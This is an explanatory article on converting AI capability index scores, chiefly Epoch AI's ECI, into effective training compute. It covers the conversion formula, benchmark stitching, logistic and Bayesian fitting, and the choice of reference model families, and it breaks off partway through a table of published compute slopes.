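# Converting AI capability index scores into effective training compute

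## What an effective-compute equivalent is

An AI model's effective-compute equivalent is the amount of training compute that a fixed reference recipe, usually an older one, would need to reach the same capability score. A recipe is everything about how a developer builds a model except the amount of compute: the architecture, the training method and the data. The score usually comes from a composite capability index, which combines each model's results on many tests into one number. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

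### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains where the 6 comes from. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter for each token.

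One example is the original Transformer, the 2017 network whose design most language models still follow. It had 213 million parameters, and its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The rule gives about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, counts the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from about 60 million parameters in lookup tables, which turn tokens into numbers with almost no arithmetic. Without them, the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the rule counts only the parameters in those parts.

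Developers often do not publish these figures. Epoch AI then estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and a utilisation rate, typically 30 to 50%. For GPT-4, even the hardware and training time come from secondhand reports, and Epoch AI allows such estimates an error of a factor of about 31 in either direction. When it has even less information, it infers compute from benchmark scores, and it warns users to exclude those estimates from any study of how scores relate to compute. Using a model with such an estimate as a reference would make the conversion circular, because its compute was inferred from its own score.

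### Benchmarks and why they run out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It can separate two models only while both get some of it right and some of it wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples where a benchmark fails to do this. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is a much better model. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Researchers call the second case saturation, and it now happens quickly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that machines took 15 years to match people on the handwritten digits of MNIST, seven years on the image collection ImageNet and nine months on the language test GLUE.

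Composite indices are a response to this. The statistical model behind the ECI gives each AI model one capability score and each benchmark one difficulty rating, and estimates them all together. Models with results on several benchmarks then link the old tests to the new ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says this "benchmark stitching" has had great empirical success, but warns that many of the benchmarks are saturating fast.

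The resulting scale has no natural unit. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 in the raw units of Ho and colleagues, who concede that such a number means little on its own. Converting the difference between two scores into compute is one way to express how large it is.

### Two curves and the gap between them

Epoch AI explains effective compute, in an undated post in its Gradient Updates newsletter, using a graph with score on the vertical axis and training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Models trained with one recipe at several sizes fall roughly along a line that rises from left to right. If a newer recipe is better, its line lies above and to the left of the old one.

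The horizontal gap between the lines is the efficiency gain, the factor by which the new recipe cuts the compute needed for a given score. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by that factor. A developer who spends 10²⁴ FLOP on a recipe six times as efficient as the reference has 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. The number depends on the reference, so an effective-compute figure without a stated reference has no definite meaning.

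The vertical gap between the two lines shows how much higher the new recipe scores with the same compute. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year, or that the score at fixed compute rises by about 0.3 raw units a year, a little over a quarter of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. These two figures are equivalent when the lines are straight and parallel.

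The fall in cost and the rise in performance matter to different people. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the fall in cost the access effect, because it lets more developers reach a given level of performance. It calls the rise in performance the performance effect, because it lets the biggest spenders reach levels nobody had reached before. The paper defines both effects for money spent on compute, so they also reflect cheaper hardware, which effective compute leaves out.

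The two readings can differ, most clearly for distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a score that another model has already reached, but it gives no way to surpass the larger model with the same compute budget. The reduction also looks so large partly because the usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute.

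Lines with different slopes cause another problem, because the horizontal gap between them depends on where one measures it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper, compares Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. Epoch AI reports the paper's results as a 6.3-fold gain for the Transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

### Earlier measurements

Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, measured how much training compute newer architectures needed to match the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which corresponds to a halving every 16 months. The result depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had come within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the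 data, and Hernandez and Brown note that the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. They also estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold since 2012, by multiplying a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs.

*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) replaced the 44-fold figure with a statistical estimate from over a hundred vision models. It found that the compute requirement halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. It also showed that the older method's answers can differ about tenfold depending on whether the accuracy threshold is easy or hard, because an early model might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one. The 95% interval still includes the earlier estimate of 16 months, so the paper corrected the method more than the number.

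*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to text. It used more than 200 evaluations, spanning 2012 to 2023, of how well models predict the next token, and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and it cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

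The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues replaced next-token prediction with the stitched capability score, which reflects some of the gains from post-training, and obtained the sixfold yearly fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes that the rate is steady. It attributes 72% of the efficiency gain at 2023 compute levels, measured in logarithms, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The gain from that switch grows with scale, so some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from using Transformers with more compute. However, the experiments were small, and the result for 2023 levels is extrapolated across several orders of magnitude.

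The table turns the estimates into yearly factors. The first three rows are arithmetic from the halving times.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet performance | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Next-token prediction | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Stitched capability score | 6× | 1–50× |
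| Epoch AI newsletter | Capability, with all training counted | 10× | 2–50× |

The last row is its author's best guess, with an 80% interval. He says the guess might change from one day to the next. None of the estimates in the table is conclusive, and the later ones are higher partly because they measure something broader.

The compute-equivalent gain applies the same idea to a single technique. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* as the extra training compute that would improve performance by the same amount as the technique. They applied it to additions made after training, such as better prompting or the use of a web browser, and most of those they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

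### The conversion formula

Within one recipe, Ho and colleagues write the score S as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute F:

S = k × ln(F) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The compute slope k is the rise in score for each unit of ln(F), and the recipe offset b is higher for a better recipe. Write the line once for a reference model with known compute F₀ and score S₀. Write it again for an imagined model on the same recipe that reaches the score S. Subtracting one from the other removes b and leaves S − S₀ = k × ln(F / F₀). Solving for F gives the conversion:

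F = F₀ × exp((S − S₀) / k)

In words, equivalent compute = reference compute × exp(score difference / k).

The formula uses the score to convert, a reference model's training compute and score on the same scale, and the compute slope k of the reference recipe. It doesn't use the scored model's own training compute, so it works even when the developer keeps that figure secret. Suppose the reference model was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, k is 0.2, and a new model scores 0.46 higher. The exponent is 0.46/0.2 = 2.3, and exp(2.3) is about 10, so the equivalent is about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the new model was actually trained with only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its recipe is about five times as efficient as the reference recipe.

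Small errors in k have large effects because k is in an exponent. A lead of one raw unit corresponds to a factor of about 150 if k is 0.20 and about 4,200 if k is 0.12. Both values come from families of Meta's LLaMA models.

F usually refers to a model that nobody has trained. Hernandez and Brown's definition also relies on a hypothetical. They imagined developers scaling up the models of 2012 to current capability with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but gave this up because nobody could observe it. They warn that the comparison yields an astronomical number without much meaning for some pairs of systems.

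The imagined model might also be impossible to train. By the rule of thumb above, using a thousand times the compute requires more parameters, more tokens or both, and there may not be enough text or chips. Extrapolating the 2024 estimate for language models over the period from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. An equivalent far above the largest model in the reference family is an extrapolation that assumes the fitted line stays straight.

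### Who uses such equivalents

Forecasters use effective compute to combine growth in training compute and in algorithmic efficiency into one measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of the most compute-intensive models at about 5× a year and improvement in algorithmic efficiency at roughly 2–6× a year. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of 10–30× a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts instead from the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It estimates the growth in effective compute needed to produce that trend, then subtracts the growth in physical compute, which leaves about 3.5× a year for algorithmic efficiency. The paper advises caution because the conversion from task length to compute is based on only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

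Policy thresholds count physical compute, which can be estimated from scores when developers don't disclose it. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a common threshold, and it used benchmark performance for those without reported details. An equivalent based on an old recipe would overstate the compute a developer used, because a modern model needs less compute to reach the same score. Epoch AI therefore compared leading language models from 2024 only with models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better. Efficiency gains also make a fixed threshold less effective over time. At a sixfold gain per year, a score that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year later.

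Developers have used effective compute to decide when to retest a model, because better training methods can make a model more dangerous without a larger training run. In an earlier version of the AI company Anthropic's safety policy, a more than fourfold rise in effective compute was one trigger for a new comprehensive assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026), uses effective compute to explain what doubling the pace of progress would mean. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. A year at double the pace would bring two normal years' growth, an 81-fold scaleup.

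## Fit the capability score

The conversion formula takes an ECI score, which comes from a statistical fit to a table of benchmark results. The table has a row for each AI model, a column for each benchmark, and a percentage score wherever a model has been tested on a benchmark. Most of the cells are empty. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, which describes the ECI's method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, enough to fill about a fifth of the cells. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

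Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself, with the same set-up for every model. The other results come from developers' reports and public leaderboards, where prompts and supporting software can differ between models. Developers might also publish only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that this could bias the scores. To limit the bias, it relies on its own runs and on independent leaderboards, because those results are published whether good or bad.

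Each cell holds an average over a whole benchmark. The ECI's equation comes from item response theory, a branch of exam statistics that normally uses answers to single questions, but for many benchmarks nobody has published those. One side effect of using averages is that splitting a benchmark into two arbitrary halves would roughly double its influence on the scores, even with the same questions.

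### The logistic equation

The equation predicts what a given model will score on a given benchmark:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, written as S in the conversion formula. D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The benchmark's slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and is unrelated to the compute slope k. The logistic function σ maps any number to a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

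Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both difficulties. Its predicted score on WeirdML is σ(0.08 × 4.6) ≈ σ(0.37), or 59%, and on ARC-AGI it is σ(0.21 × 4.6) ≈ σ(0.97), or 72%. For a model with an ECI of 140, the predicted scores are 39% on WeirdML and 24% on ARC-AGI (Epoch AI gives 25% for ARC-AGI, presumably because it used an unrounded slope). Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

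The equation also runs backwards. If s is the score, then

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α

Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI. The WeirdML score alone implies an ECI of 150, and the ARC-AGI score alone implies an ECI of 145. A least-squares fit to these two scores would give an ECI of about 145.6, because a change of a few ECI points shifts the expected ARC-AGI score much more than the expected WeirdML score.

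Benchmark scores near 0% or 100% are much less informative about a model's capability than scores near 50%. On WeirdML, one percentage point corresponds to half an ECI point at a score of 50%, but to 2.6 ECI points at 95%.

A model that has taken two benchmarks lets us place both on the same scale. If both benchmarks have slopes of 1 and the model scores 90% on one and 10% on the other, the easier benchmark is 2.2 units below the model and the harder one is 2.2 units above it, so the benchmarks are 4.4 units apart. A newer model that has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 50% is then 2.2 units above the older model. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the fit needs many benchmarks with models in common.

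### The original fit

Ho and colleagues had 255 numbers to find: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. They could set two of these by convention. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusted the numbers to minimise the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a penalty (L² regularisation) that discourages extreme values. The fit usually takes a few seconds. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

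The fit uses no data on training compute or release dates. The conversion depends on this, because if compute had helped set the scores, a compute slope measured from them would partly reflect the relationship between compute and capability that the fit had assumed.

The equation predicts scores fairly well. In a test that repeatedly held back a tenth of the data, it had an R² of 0.86, so it explained 86% of the variation in scores, and its predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. It is less accurate when developers specialise. Anthropic's Claude models score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A single overall score does not show such differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that OpenAI model 166 overall, 170 on mathematics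 and 164 on software engineering.

To calculate error bars, Ho and colleagues changed one model's capability until the total misfit had risen by 5%. The resulting range shows how tightly the data constrain a score, but it has no probability attached.

### The Bayesian version

In 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fitting method to better justify its uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The logistic equation stayed the same, but the new fit produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, called draws, instead of one best set. A model's published ECI is its average capability over the draws. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those draws, so if the statistical model is right, there is a 90% chance that the capability is inside the interval.

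The new fit also treats errors differently. It assumes that actual scores scatter around the expected score μ according to a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the range between 0 and 1, with

standard deviation = 2n√(μ(1 − μ))

Here n is the benchmark's own noise level. If n is 0.10, the scatter is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. The beta version counts a five-point miss more heavily near 0% or 100%, whereas least squares counted it the same everywhere. It also gives noisy benchmarks less influence on the capability scores. Because a beta distribution never produces exactly 0 or 1, Epoch AI first changes benchmark scores of 0% to 0.1% and scores of 100% to 99.9%.

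The rule for including a model also became stricter. At least four of the model's scores must fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts benchmarks on a common range. Four scores near 100% would show that a model is above the level of those benchmarks, but not how far above. Models that meet the rule keep all their scores, including those outside that range.

Finally, Epoch AI rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These two models therefore have no uncertainty on the ECI scale, but their capabilities are no better known than those of other models. The rescaling moves the uncertainty about them into the other models' intervals. In the table Epoch AI published in September 2026, the interval is 151.3 to 155.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, 158.7 to 164.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 85.6 to 103.4 for LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. Compute slopes come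 from small open models like LLaMA-7B, so the widest intervals affect k most.

The two scores in a comparison are correlated across draws. If a draw stretches the bottom of the scale, LLaMA-7B and the larger LLaMA models move together, so the gaps between them can be known more precisely than their positions. The uncertainty of a gap therefore has to come from calculating the gap within each draw.

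### Two free choices that cancel

Benchmark results determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged. Multiplying them all by some factor and dividing every slope by that factor leaves α(C − D) unchanged. Whoever builds the index can therefore choose the zero point and the unit size.

Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The Bayesian fit instead starts with difficulties that sum to 0 and slopes whose geometric mean is 1, then converts to the scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the 2025 paper's raw units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81, which is 0.84 below GPT-5. That gap equals 20 ECI points, so one raw unit is about 23.8 ECI points.

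Neither choice affects the conversion. Call the stretch p and the shift q, so that the new score is S′ = pS + q, with p positive. The reference recipe follows S = k × ln(F) + b. Substituting gives

S′ = pk × ln(F) + (pb + q)

The compute slope on the new scale is k′ = pk. The exponent in the conversion becomes

(S′ − S₀′)/k′ = p(S − S₀)/(pk) = (S − S₀)/k

The shift disappears in the subtraction and the stretch in the division. The equivalent compute is the same on both scales.

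The proof works only if k and the scores are on the same scale. The average k in the 2025 paper is 0.168 raw units, or 4.0 ECI points. The same scaling converts the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 from 1.05 raw units to 25 points. Dividing the gap by k in either unit gives an exponent of 6.25 and a factor of about 520. Dividing the 25 points by the raw k would give a factor above 10⁶⁴, which is obviously wrong. Combining the paper's k with raw scores from the Bayesian fit is a subtler mistake, because both are called "raw" but their units differ.

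### Why the scale can't bend

A non-linear rescaling of the scores changes the effective compute estimate, even if it preserves every model's rank. Suppose a reference family has three models that used 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and score 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.4 to the score. A new model that scores 2.0 is 0.8 above the largest of them, so its effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP.

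If we square all the scores, the family has 0.16, 0.64 and 1.44, and the new model has 4.0. A straight line through the family rises by 0.64 for each tenfold increase in compute, and the new model is 2.56 above the largest member. That is four factors of ten, so the equivalent is 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the earlier answer. The squared scores curve slightly against log compute, which an analyst with many models would see but could easily miss with three or four noisy ones.

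Equal intervals matter mainly when the new model scores above the whole family, which is the usual case. In the September 2026 table, for example, the largest Llama 3.1 model scores 129 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162. Within the family's range, a model that scores between the second and third members has an effective compute between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

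The ECI's intervals come from the logistic curve. On any given benchmark, one unit of capability always corresponds to the same change in log-odds, the ln(s/(1 − s)) in the reversed equation. If the benchmark's slope is 1, a rise from 50% to 73% takes one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

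### Whether the intervals mean anything

Critics can object that this equality comes from the chosen curve, and that the spacing of ECI points is therefore a convention, like the spacing of IQ points. The equation assumes that going from 50% to 73% takes as much added ability as going from 73% to 88% on every benchmark, from coding to common sense, but nobody has measured whether it does. A different S-shaped curve would put the models in much the same order but space them differently, and if each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine little beyond the order. Only the assumed shape makes it possible to tell whether a sudden rise in scores comes from faster progress in the models or from a batch of newer benchmarks with steeper slopes.

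A check in the 2025 paper gives the objection some support. Ho and colleagues refitted the data with a clipped straight line, on which scores rise evenly with capability until they hit 0% or 100%. Going from 88% to 95% represents about the same capability gain as going from 50% to 73% on the logistic curve, but less than a third as much on the clipped line. Yet the line and the curve predicted benchmark scores almost equally well, with R² values of 0.868 and 0.864 respectively. Predicting benchmark scores well is therefore good evidence that one number can summarise a model, but rather weak evidence for how to space the numbers.

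The better reply uses a measurement from outside the index. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues took the models with both measurements, used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested the line on the rest. The R² was 0.85. The same exercise with a single benchmark, GPQA Diamond, gave 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. (FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.)

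On the fitted line, each additional raw unit of capability corresponds to a time horizon roughly 40 times as long. The time horizon doubles about every 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points Epoch AI quoted when it launched the index.

This is evidence about spacing, because equal steps in score correspond to roughly equal ratios of task length. It isn't decisive, because a slight bend in the scale would barely lower the R², and because the two scales share an assumption. METR also gets its time horizons by fitting a logistic curve, in its case against the logarithm of task length.

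The conversion requires only that the reference recipe's score rise linearly with log compute, not that ECI points measure equal amounts of intelligence, so it can still hold despite much of the objection. We can test this linearity within the family's range using models whose training compute is known.

### Indices that average percentages

A simpler approach is to average each model's percentage scores, as the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) does. In June 2026 its evaluations included Terminal-Bench Hard for coding, Tau2-bench Telecom for customer service and GDPval-AA for office work. GDPval-AA produces an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons and has no maximum, so it must be rescaled before it can be averaged with percentages. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style benchmarks out of the ECI.

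An average is easy to understand and requires no assumptions about curves. But every model has to take every test, and unless the index weights the tests, a percentage point on an easy test counts as much as one on a hard test. The ceiling at 100% is a bigger problem for conversion. The table uses the logistic equation to show how the average of WeirdML and ARC-AGI scores changes as capability rises in equal steps.

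| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Average | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 24% | 32% | |
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 66% | 34 points |
| 160 | 76% | 96% | 86% | 20 points |
| 170 | 88% | 99% | 94% | 8 points |
| 180 | 94% | 100% | 97% | 3 points |

Suppose a reference recipe gains 10 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, and its two models score 140 and 150. A new model that scores 180 is 30 points above the larger one, which converts to a thousand times the compute. On the average benchmark score, the recipe gains 34 points from a tenfold increase and the new model is only 31 points ahead of the larger one, which converts to about eight times the compute. Even a perfect average would convert to only about ten times, however capable the model.

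An averaged index would do little harm over a short stretch in the middle of its range. Its publisher can also replace tests as models saturate them, but each replacement starts a new scale, and converting scores then requires running the reference family on the new tests too. The ECI has no maximum, but saturation still affects it. When a model scores near the maximum on most of its benchmarks, its ECI score depends on the few that remain hard, and the interval around that score widens.

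### Why old scores move

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together each time, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. The hardest benchmarks are one likely source of such changes. When Ho and colleagues did their fit, few models had scored well on these benchmarks, so most results were on the flat bottom of the curve. They suspected that the fit had therefore overestimated the benchmarks' difficulty. If results from stronger models later lower the difficulty estimate for a benchmark, the scores of other models tested on it can shift too.

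ECI scores also depend on the two models that set the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If new data narrowed the raw gap between them from 0.84 to 0.80, each raw unit would become 25 ECI points instead of 23.8. A model one raw unit above GPT-5 would then go from 173.8 to 175 without any change in its own results. Epoch AI has said it may also revisit the choice of these two models.

The published tables show such movements. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in one Epoch AI edition and 153.06 in the September 2026 table. With a k of 4 ECI points, that difference changes the compute equivalent by about a quarter. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.06 in the September table and 162 in Lee's article. Sometimes the definition of an entry changes too. An older Epoch AI table lists each reasoning setting separately and gives GPT-5 nano 138.81 on its high setting, while the September table has one entry for the model,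 at 141.11.

Comparisons across editions are therefore risky. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. This is 8 points above the 166 that Lee gives for GPT-6 Astra, but part of that lead could come from a refit between the two publications. The proof that shift and stretch cancel does not apply here, because a refit changes individual difficulties and slopes, which no single shift and stretch can undo.

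Anyone publishing a compute equivalent should take the new model's score, the reference model's score and k from the same table, and state the table's date and the fitting method. Epoch AI's code is public, so another researcher can repeat the fit if they have a saved copy of the benchmark results.

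## Choose a reference family and measure its compute slope

Besides the new model's score, the conversion needs F₀, S₀ and k, which come from two separate choices. The first is the level anchor, a reference model with a known score S₀ and known training compute F₀. The answer refers to this model's training recipe. The second is the slope anchor, a reference family whose models of different sizes show how fast the score rises with compute, which gives k.

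The level anchor and k can come from the same family or from different ones. For example, an analyst could use GPT-4 as the level anchor and take k from Meta's Llama models. The result would be the compute that GPT-4's recipe needs to reach the score, assuming it improves with compute at the same rate as Llama's.

### Why errors in k grow with distance

An error in the level anchor changes every equivalent by the same factor. If F₀ is twice the true value, every equivalent doubles. If S₀ is 2 ECI points too high and k is 4 points, every equivalent is too low by a factor of exp(2/4), or about 1.6. The ratio between two models' equivalents is exp((S₁ − S₂)/k), which doesn't depend on the level anchor.

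The effect of an error in k, by contrast, grows with the distance between S and S₀, because the exponent is (S − S₀)/k. Overstating k by 10% reduces the exponent by about a tenth, which has little effect on the answer when the exponent is 1 but changes it 2.5-fold when the exponent is 10. The table compares the highest and lowest values of k that Ho and colleagues found in single families.

| Lead over the level anchor | k = 0.20 raw (4.76 points) | k = 0.12 raw (2.86 points) | Disagreement |
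|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.9× | 5.8× | 2-fold |
| 10 points | 8.2× | 33× | 4-fold |
| 20 points | 67× | 1,100× | 16-fold |
| 40 points | 4,400× | 1,200,000× | 270-fold |

A level anchor that scores close to the new model therefore makes the answer less sensitive to k. But a high-scoring anchor usually has a recent recipe, so you can't use it to estimate how much compute an old recipe would need.

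### What a reference family needs

Ideally, the members of a family would differ only in compute, but real families only come close. The smallest LLaMA model was trained on about 149 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 21. Developers often train small models for longer than is efficient because small models are cheaper to run. A somewhat larger model trained on less text would have scored better with the same training compute. The small models therefore score below the best the recipe could achieve with their compute, which makes the family's line steeper than the recipe's best possible line.

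A wide range of compute makes k less sensitive to errors in the scores. If the top and bottom scores each have an independent error of 2 ECI points, the error in the slope between them is about 2.8/ln(R), where R is the ratio of the largest compute to the smallest. The error is 1.1 points for a 14-fold range, as in LLaMA, and 0.4 points for a thousandfold range.

Adding very small models to widen the range is risky. An older Epoch AI table lists six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's family of programming models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. If all six were trained on the same amount of text, compute is proportional to parameters, and their scores give a k of 7.9 ECI points, or 5.1 without the smallest model. That model scores almost 20 points below the next one up, and few benchmarks are easy enough to measure it well.

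Measuring the slope also requires knowing each member's compute, at least relative to the others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives Llama 2's training data as 1.8 trillion tokens, while *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) gives 2 trillion. If all sizes were trained on the same text, this disagreement affects the level but not k.

Compute errors that vary with model size change k. For Llama 3.2 1B, *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses the rule of thumb and gives 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, but *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives 5.29 × 10²³. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rule gives 7.2 × 10²³ and *Scaling with Collapse* gives 3.85 × 10²⁴. The higher figures match a count that includes the compute for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, and assumes a 128,000-token window throughout training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used an 8,000-token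 window for the main stage of pre-training and extended it to 128,000 only afterwards. The higher count inflates the estimates for the smallest models most, which narrows the range of compute and makes k too large.

Distillation has the opposite effect. Distilled small members score too high for their listed compute, which makes k too small. Adding back the missing compute requires a judgement about what to include. *Scaling with Collapse* gives 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Google's Gemma 3 12B alone, 2.46 × 10²⁴ including running its teacher model, and 5.80 × 10²⁴ including the teacher's training as well.

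Finally, every member needs enough benchmark results to qualify for an ECI score, preferably on the same benchmarks. Not every benchmark helps to measure the slope. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the family's scores rise from 11% to 51% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 79.8% to 82.8% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Scores also depend on test conditions. The paper reports 35.6% on GSM8K for the 33B model, while Epoch AI's older table has 44%.

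### A worked fit

LLaMA meets most of these requirements. The parameter and token counts below come from Touvron and colleagues, the FLOP from the rule of thumb, and the scores from Epoch AI's older table. The fifth column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of each model's compute to the smallest model's.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | ln(F/F₇B) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 4.0 × 10²² | 0 | 96.0 |
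| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 0.66 | 100.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 1.92 | 108.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 2.61 | 111.7 |

Call the fifth column x and the ECI score S. The least-squares slope is

k = Σ(x − x̄)(S − S̄) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and S̄ are the averages, 1.30 and 104.2. The top line comes to 25.6 and the bottom line to 4.20, so k is about 6.1 ECI points. A tenfold increase in compute adds 6.1 × 2.3 ≈ 14 points. All four models are within 0.7 points of the line.

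The fit is close, but four models leave only two degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval for k still runs from 4.7 to 7.5 points. That interval also leaves out the uncertainty in the scores themselves, and the interval for LLaMA-7B's score is almost 18 points wide.

The same calculation for Llama 2 gives a k of 7.0, with a 95% interval from −1 to 15. Its 34B model scores less than a point above the 13B model. Because the interval includes zero, the data from this family alone are consistent with compute having no effect.

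When a family's models don't fall exactly on the fitted line, a point on the line is a better level anchor than any single model, because the line averages out the differences between them. For example, Llama 3.1 has a k of 3.2 in the same table. With that k, GPT-5's score of 150 converts to 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP if the 70B model is the anchor and 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP if the 405B model is.

### The published values

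Ho and colleagues estimated k for three families and averaged the results. In a second analysis they included distilled models, which added a fourth family, Qwen 2.5. The last column gives the refits from Epoch AI's older table.

| Source of k | Raw units | In ECI points | Refit, ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
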